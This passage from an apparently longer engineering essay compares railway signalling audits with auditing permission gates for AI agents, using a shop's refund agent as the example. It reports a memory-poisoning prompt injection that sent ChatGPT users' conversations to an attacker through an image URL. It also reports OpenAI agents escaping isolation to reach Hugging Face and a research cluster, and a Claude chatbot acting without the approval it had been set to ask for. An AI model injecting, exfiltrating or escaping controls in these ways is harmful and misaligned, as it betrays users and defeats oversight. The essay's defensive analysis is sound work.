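Staff often assume that a permission ends when they withdraw it or start a new task. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested whether this was true of five commercial agents, mainly in May and June 2026. They granted each agent a permission where the product allowed it and tried tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the permission, repeated the tasks and checked whether the menus showed the change.

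In Cowork, testers allowed the agent to delete files in a folder. A warning in the product indicated that the permission would end when a new task began. The new task started without it, but the old task stayed in the history and could still delete files when reopened. The only ways the testers found to withdraw the permission permanently were to uninstall the app or, where the operating system allows it, to withdraw the permission there.

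Michael and Roesner also set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. They reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic on 2 July. The menu had shown the correct setting throughout, so reading it back would not have revealed the problem.

Of the 21 research prototypes of permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and two of those only between sessions. Their findings about the commercial products may already be out of date, because companies change such products quickly. Michael and Roesner could also observe only the products' behaviour, not their code.

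The method is useful however the current versions behave. When the shop withdraws a token, an engineer should try to make a refund with it and confirm that the payment service refuses. After withdrawing a user's approval, somebody should reopen an old task that had it and try the same action. Old sessions need attention too, since Anthropic warns that one left open for weeks may lag behind a change of rules. Closing all sessions after an important withdrawal is inconvenient but easier than finding the ones that still have the old permission.

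### What to check again, and when

The shop needs to decide in advance which events trigger new checks. Programs can repeat all their checks every time, because this takes minutes at most. People have less time, so they should concentrate on what has changed and anything that depends on it.

| Event | What people review | What programs and test calls check |
|---|---|---|
| The gate restarts or a standby takes over | Any failed check | Fingerprint, calls that the gate must refuse, totals per order |
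| A day passes without changes | Any failed check | Fingerprint, calls that the gate must refuse |
| Someone changes a rule, a limit or the allowlist | The changed entry and all others for the same tool, against the written policy | All formal rules and stored test cases, then the running gate |
| A tool or the service behind it changes | Schema, defaults and units | The same, plus a real refund compared with the bank statement |
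| The supplier updates the engine | The engine's assumptions and any changed defaults | The same, plus recorded calls replayed through both versions |
| Someone withdraws a grant | The list of tokens and approvals | The withdrawn token, and an old task that had the approval |
| The written policy changes | Every rule based on the changed sentences, including the ceiling and the floor | All formal rules and stored test cases, then the running gate |

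The record of each change should state which other entries depend on it, so the reviewer knows where to look. It should also list any data that a restart or a switch to the standby does not carry over, and the test that shows how the gate restores them. In Hong Kong, a complete list might have led the contractor to test the conflict zones.

Temporary rules need a review date. On British railways, a temporary speed restriction normally lasts no more than six months, but some on the Cambrian line had been in place since 2014. Network Rail had not made them permanent because it hoped to close or upgrade the crossings. The RBC would have kept permanent restrictions in the memory that survives a restart. When the shop's temporary limit comes up for review, the head of customer service should either make it permanent or remove it. The limit should not expire automatically, because the gate would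 then allow larger refunds without anyone having decided to allow them.

If a check fails, the engineers should stop the agent and save the gate's logs, its loaded configuration and its database before they restart anything. On the Cambrian line, staff spent more than five hours trying to restore normal service and had no instructions about what to keep. They deleted the database and let the system overwrite its logs, so RAIB could establish only the probable cause of the failure.

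## How far the railway evidence applies to agents

The argument for auditing an agent gate's configuration as railways audit site data has four premises:

1. Proof or thorough validation removes most errors from the engine.
2. The dangerous errors that remain are in the data and the specification.
3. An agent gate has the same structure as an interlocking, with one general engine and a separate configuration for each deployment.
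4. Railway audits reduce errors in data and specifications.

If all four are true, similar audits should make agent gates safer. There is good evidence that proof removes engine errors. But nobody has measured how many of the remaining failures come from data, and agents differ from trains in ways that limit what an audit can find.

### Bugs in proved programs

The driverless metro on line 14 in Paris has run for more than 20 years without a known bug in its proved software, but a single success could be luck. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) carried out a broader test outside the railways. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent.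 Such protocols are notoriously hard to program, and mature systems without proofs have many known protocol bugs. The researchers found no protocol bugs in the three proved systems.

They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. One server treated every network read as a complete request and crashed when only part of one arrived. Another bug let a client hide a second command inside an ordinary request. Two of the tool bugs could make the tools accept an incorrect program as proved.

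Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three prototypes are a small sample. However, lecture notes from MIT describe similar findings for CompCert, a partly proved compiler, with bugs found in the unproved parts and none in the proved core.

These results support the first premise but complicate the second. Most of the remaining bugs were in connecting code, which is in neither the proved core nor the configuration. Agent gates have such code too, and the two Cedar vulnerabilities from 2026 were in it. An audit of the configuration alone would miss them. The study didn't examine configuration data, so it cannot show how many failures wrong data would have caused.

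It is harder to judge engines that engineers have validated thoroughly but not proved, because suppliers and railways publish very little about unsafe failures. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, made a rare attempt to estimate how often they occur in SIL 4 equipment. Four types of interlocking and the ETCS equipment on trains had together run for about 710 million hours, or 81,000 years, without a known accident caused by an unsafe failure. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Short assumed one accident, which gives a rate of 1.4 per billion hours. (This is not a strict upper limit. At that rate, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no accident in so many hours.)

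Most unsafe failures don't cause an accident, so Short used a ratio from trains that pass red signals in Britain, where there had been about 500 potentially dangerous cases for every accident. A similar ratio for signalling would imply between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per billion hours, whereas the standards associate SIL 4 with one to ten. Short attributes much of the gap to missing data about other equipment. With plausible guesses for some of that equipment, the estimate falls to about ten.

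The record is therefore consistent with very reliable equipment but doesn't confirm it. Short also counts accidents from any unsafe failure, so the estimate can't distinguish the reliability of the engine from the quality of the site data.

### Surveys of failures by cause

Testing whether the remaining errors are mostly in data and specifications would require a large sample of failures sorted by cause. The nearest thing is *Out of control* (2003), a booklet about control system failures in general from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the booklet's results for 34 incidents. The incident counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

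| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specifications are the largest cause, which supports half of the premise. But the survey has no category for site data, so a wrong value could come under design, installation or a later change. The incidents are also old, because HSE kept the analysis from its 1995 edition, and HSE used them to show that obvious defects could have been prevented. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true share for specifications anywhere between about 29% and 61%.

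Railway statistics are even less informative. They count wrong-side failures, which leave the signalling in a dangerous state. According to Short, European figures for 2011 to 2015 show just under 500 a year but give no details of the equipment or the causes. The problem extends beyond railways. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) found that accident data rarely document software faults and specification errors in a useful way.

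Some failures go unnoticed and so are missing from the statistics. ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) explains that at many signal boxes, a signaller has to be looking at the right part of the panel at the right moment to notice that a track circuit has failed to detect a train.

Individual investigations do show that data errors reach working railways. On 29 December 2008, a driver waiting at a red signal at Milton Keynes saw it turn green while another train was still on the line ahead. The new signalling had entered service the day before. RAIB (2010) reports that the SSI data for that signal lacked a check on whether the track ahead was occupied. The designer of the neighbouring interlocking had changed the information the two interlockings exchanged, and this one's designer had not fully understood the consequences. A checker and a tester both missed the omission.

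RAIB learned of other SSI data errors that had escaped detection at Rugby, Glasgow Central, Peterborough and Shenfield between 2005 and 2009. The rules had not required anyone to report the Milton Keynes incident to RAIB immediately, and RAIB reviewed it after a train operator asked. There may be other cases that no one asked RAIB to review.

Other dangerous failures had different causes. Taylor and colleagues cite the Clapham crash of 1988, in which a wiring fault let a train run into the back of another at high speed, and a collision in similar circumstances at Waterloo in 2017. The failures described earlier also had mixed causes. The error at La Milesse was in the site data, but although the product there was validated, nobody has shown that it was formally proved. The failures on the Cambrian line and in Hong Kong were in software and its design.

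Counting published cases would not reliably show how often each cause occurs, because investigators choose cases for what they can teach. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2024) on wrong-side failures covers only issues that have recurred, that the industry has not fully addressed and that could contribute to a fatal accident. The reports also do not state how many data sets were in service without errors.

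The railway evidence supports the premise that dangerous errors can remain in the data and the specification even when the engine is sound, and that they sometimes pass several checks. This is enough to justify an audit, but not to claim that most failures come from configuration.

### A larger share of a smaller risk

People sometimes say that proving the engine correct moves the risk into the data. Suppose a group of gates has 100 dangerous failures over some period, 60 from engine errors and 40 from data errors. A proof removes nearly all of the 60 engine failures. These numbers, like all those in the table below, are invented.

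| Situation | Engine failures | Data failures | Total | Share from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| After the proof | 1 | 40 | 41 | 98% |
| After the proof, with less careful data checks | 1 | 60 | 61 | 98% |
| After the proof, with a good data audit | 1 | 20 | 21 | 95% |

The share of failures caused by data rises from 40% to 98%, but no risk has moved to the data. The data cause 40 failures both before and after the proof, while the total falls by more than half. Risk moves to the data only if data failures become more frequent, as in the third row. Even there, the gates are safer than before, because data failures would have to reach 99 to cancel the benefit of the proof.

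The share is also a poor measure of an audit, because it hardly changes even when a good audit halves the data failures in the table. The audit is worth doing because it prevents 20 failures, and it would have prevented the same 20 before the proof. The proof matters to the decision only because further work on the engine could now prevent at most one failure, so the next hour is better spent on the data.

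ORR reports that equipment which automatically brakes trains at important signals removed about 85% of the risk from trains passing red signals on the British main line. That risk has shrunk so much that wrong-side failures are now the main signalling risk, even if they have not become more common.

A proof might make data failures more frequent if people check less carefully because they trust the engine or each other. In one wrong-side failure, a wiring mistake went unnoticed for 11 days. Network Rail listed testers' assumptions about how much testing others were doing among the underlying causes. The checkers at La Milesse made a similar assumption. For agents, the closest evidence is Yan's experiment, in which people who had written their own rules approved more of the overreaching actions they were asked about. None of these cases measures what happens after a proof, so the effect is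 plausible but unproven.

Data risk can also grow for reasons unrelated to proof. Taylor and colleagues give three such reasons for the railway: more complex data contain more errors, automation gives people fewer chances to step in, and heavier traffic gives each error more opportunities to cause an accident. All three apply to a shop that adds rules, stops reviewing individual refunds and lets its agent serve ten times as many customers.

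### How much audits achieve

Audits can help by removing errors. Before the line through La Milesse opened, two checkers found 87 errors in the typed data for two of its radio block centres. Automatic checks can find errors that people miss. Ter Beek and colleagues report a trial of Siemens's data-checking tool on deliberately corrupted data. Engineers expected to find three errors, but the tool found four. The extra one was a real defect that manual review had missed.

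The size of the benefit is unknown. No study in this record compares similar railways with and without a particular audit, and Taylor and colleagues say that nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered in signalling.

Correcting errors can also introduce new ones. According to RAIB, correcting an earlier error at Milton Keynes led to more incorrect data. The contractors had also given the checkers poor-quality data and sent some data straight to the testers. An audit procedure that looks adequate on paper may achieve little if people are rushing to meet a deadline.

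Two of RAIB's findings would apply directly to a gate. Network Rail had not given enough guidance on when a change requires repeating earlier checks, and nobody had clearly specified the interfaces between interlockings. Network Rail agreed to correct both. A shop likewise needs guidance on repeating checks and a clearly specified interface when the team that maintains its order database changes what the gate can read from it.

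### Where agents differ from trains

Railway signalling and agent permission systems have gates that work in similar ways, but the gates' surroundings differ. A station's layout stays the same for years, and the signaller can request only the routes that engineers have listed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a similar contrast between phones and agents. A developer builds an Android app for a fixed set of tasks, so the permissions it needs are known when the user installs it. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task can change while the agent works.

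The railway's main hazards are also few and have long been agreed, whereas nobody has a complete list of the harms a general-purpose agent might cause. The shop's refund agent is much closer to the railway, because any accountant would recognise its hazards.

Attackers are a larger difference. Suppose a gap in the shop's rules affects one in 100,000 ordinary requests and the agent handles 1,000 requests a day. With these invented numbers, the gap would cause a wrong payment about once every 100 days. An attacker who found it could use it fifty times in an afternoon. Train drivers don't search for data errors to exploit, which is partly why the wrong speed at La Milesse remained harmless for almost two and a half years.

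An auditor of a gate therefore cannot dismiss an error because the situation that triggers it is rare. Checking a sample of typical calls gives weak evidence that the gate will stop an attacker. A solver that compares every possible request with a ceiling is much better suited to the problem.

Harm can also come from a sequence of calls that each look acceptable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a document or website planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. Saving a memory and loading an image are both ordinary actions, so a gate that judged each one separately might well have allowed both.

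The paper analyses 11 real attacks on agents and lists the security principles each one violated. All 11 let information flow where it should not have gone. At least six also involved an agent with more permissions than it needed. An audit of allowlists and grants could have found many of those excess permissions, but a complete defence would also have to track where information goes after the agent reads it.

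Railways have milder versions of some of these problems. Milton Keynes shows that a change in a neighbouring system can make site data unsafe. ETCS also relies on facts that people enter, such as a train's braking capability. ORR warns that if someone enters too high a value, the system cannot safely supervise the train's speed or stopping point. This is a particular concern for freight trains, whose make-up varies from trip to trip. But the person entering the data has no reason to deceive the system, whereas an attacker who influences a model may make it supply false arguments.

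Other differences favour agents. Testing a speed limit on the track requires a train, a crew and a free line, whereas a shop can replay thousands of recorded calls through a copy of its gate in minutes. Correcting two lines of data at La Milesse took more than four months, but a shop could usually correct a limit and repeat its tests the same day.

A gate that controls an agent can also log every decision, which provides the totals needed to calculate failure rates. The railway record lacks these totals. If the shop reviews a random sample of 3,000 permitted refunds and finds none that broke the policy, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 permitted refunds break it. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise a violation and that future requests resemble past ones, so the estimate doesn't cover attackers who have yet to appear.

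The railway comparison is a good guide to auditing the refund agent's limits, schemas and grants. It covers only part of the danger from a coding agent with a shell and internet access, because nobody can list all the actions or agree on all the hazards beforehand.

### Is the model the main risk?

Some people would rather put the effort into improving the model. A model that reliably ignored planted instructions and judged customers' claims well would seldom propose a harmful call, so the gate would have little to block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences in the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

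It replies that the model should not be the only barrier. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and a model may behave differently between runs or after a small change in its input. A second model acting as a guard can help, but attackers can prepare one attack for each model and combine them to get past both. A gate checks the proposed action whether it results from an attacker, a mistake or a goal of the model's own.

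This is a good reason to have a gate, but it does not answer much of the objection. Suppose the refund agent pays 1,000 refunds a month, averaging 60 euros, and 5% go to customers who were not entitled to them. The shop loses 3,000 euros a month even though every payment is within the limit. Auditing the limit would not reduce that loss, but a better model would. Similarly, NOMOS allowed payments that nobody had requested, because the rules permitted the recipients. The gate is more useful against rare, very large losses, such as a single refund of 20,000 euros.

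A capable model might also find a way round the gate, which is more worrying. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face through a package service also used that service to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters too. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards, but no outside attacker was directing the agents.

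*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this shows poor containment, not that containment is impossible, because the controls did not fully cover the shared service. That diagnosis is convincing, but identifying a missing control after an escape is much easier than showing beforehand that none is missing. A capable agent could look for weaknesses like the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in connecting code.

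Railway audits offer little help in judging whether a gate can withstand an agent that attacks it, because signallers do not normally try to break into the interlocking. Security engineers need to treat a capable agent as a possible attacker of the gate. They should keep the connecting code small and use hostile inputs to test both that code and every shared service the agent can reach.

### What fixed rules cannot express

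*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts a different objection, that formal rules cannot express instructions such as those about "sensitive data". The shop would have the same difficulty if its policy were to refund customers with reasonable complaints.

The gate could use a second language model to judge whether a complaint is reasonable, but then nobody could state exactly which refunds the gate permits, let alone prove it. An attacker could also try to manipulate that model.

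Another approach, information-flow control, replaces the vague term with a fact about where the data came from. For example, the system labels everything from the customer database and blocks it from leaving the company. This works well in ordinary programs. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so the safe choice is to give its output the labels of all its inputs. Before long, everything has every label, and the gate must either block ordinary work or allow exceptions that somebody has to authorise.

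A rule can still limit the damage even if it does not express the whole purpose. An interlocking checks that the route to platform 4 is safe, and people decide whether to send the train there. In the shop, the model or a member of staff can judge whether a complaint is reasonable, while the gate enforces the 200-euro limit, a cap on the total for each order and payment to the original card. If the shop removes a permission and the gate otherwise works as before, every call that was forbidden stays forbidden, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

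A cautious gate will refuse some legitimate calls, and someone then has to deal with them. Railways have the same problem whenever signalling fails safely and stops the trains. Staff get traffic moving again with procedures that, as ORR notes, depend on good communication and have few engineering controls. The shop has a similar problem each time the gate passes a refund to staff. An employee who handles 50 of these in a morning may have no limit on the amount and no automatic check on the order, so the audit should also cover the employee's refund screen.
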